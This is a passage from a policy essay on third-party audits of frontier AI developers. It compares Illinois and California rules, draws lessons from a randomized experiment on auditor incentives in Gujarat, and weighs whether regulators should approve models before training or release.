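Illinois mostly avoids this by exempting companies below its revenue threshold. Companies above the threshold that train frontier models already spend heavily on computing, so the audit fee alone is unlikely to drive many of them out. Staff time and delay might cost more, especially if several states require separate audits. California's SB 813 requires its agency to accept equivalent existing audits where practicable, which is a sensible way to reduce the burden.

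Exempting developers with low revenue also has a disadvantage, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory funded by investors could train an extremely capable model without needing an audit, as long as it sold nothing. A threshold based on spending or computing power would cover such a laboratory.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

In Illinois the developer does both. The ban on tying payment to the result prevents the crudest pressure, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, CalMatters reports. Stationing auditors inside the companies could add social pressure. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who go for Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

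The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the environmental regulator already required some factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the others to hire and pay their own auditors as before. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements to catch false readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate work.

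Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

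This is strong evidence that the way auditors are hired and paid can corrupt an audit, and that changing it can reduce the harm itself. Because the researchers chose at random which plants got the changes, differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the results. But they introduced several changes together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally, repeating measurements or offering bonuses.

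At these plants, a technician can measure smoke against a numerical limit, and another can repeat the measurement. Some AI audit questions can be checked in a similar way, such as whether a monitor was switched on during every training run. Others, such as whether a safety manager has real authority, depend on judgement, and two honest auditors might disagree. AI also has only a few frontier developers and qualified auditors, so a random draw might offer little choice. Reputation may matter more in such a small field, though it could push auditors towards either honesty or leniency.

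These differences are reasons to adapt the reform rather than ignore it. A state could collect fees from developers, appoint auditors from a qualified list and rotate them every few years. It could also pay a second team to repeat a sample of the checks without telling the first team which ones. California's experts have suggested that the state consider assigning auditors. Illinois could assign them too without changing what its audits cover.

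### Permission before training or release

None of the American rules requires a frontier developer to obtain approval before it trains or releases a model. If an Illinois auditor found that a developer had broken its promises, the attorney general could seek a fine, but the act does not authorise officials to withdraw the model. The shutdown power that California's experts want would be more like grounding an aircraft than certifying one, since officials would use it after discovering a danger. Some countries require advance checks for particular uses of AI. Cooley reports that Vietnam's law requires high-risk systems to pass assessments and independent testing before deployment.

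Advance approval makes the most sense for irreversible harms, because a fine or a shutdown might come too late. It also has the largest drawbacks. A regulator would need a standard for passing, enough experts to apply it quickly, and a way to avoid delays like those in drug approval. Without a clear standard, officials might approve everything or refuse models for arbitrary reasons.

It is also hard to decide when to require approval. Approval before release would not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. Approval before training would have, but a regulator would then have no finished model to test and would have to rely on the developer's plans and results from earlier models. A more practical rule might let training begin under basic safeguards and require permission to continue once the model reached a specified level of ability. For example, a developer might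 have to show that its sandboxes and monitors worked before further training a model with advanced hacking skills.

The regulator would still need to know whether the developer's evidence was true. Promise audits could supply some of that information, so they would be useful even to people who think approval is necessary. The FAA already had the power to refuse the 737 MAX, but Boeing never gave it the result of the MCAS simulator test.
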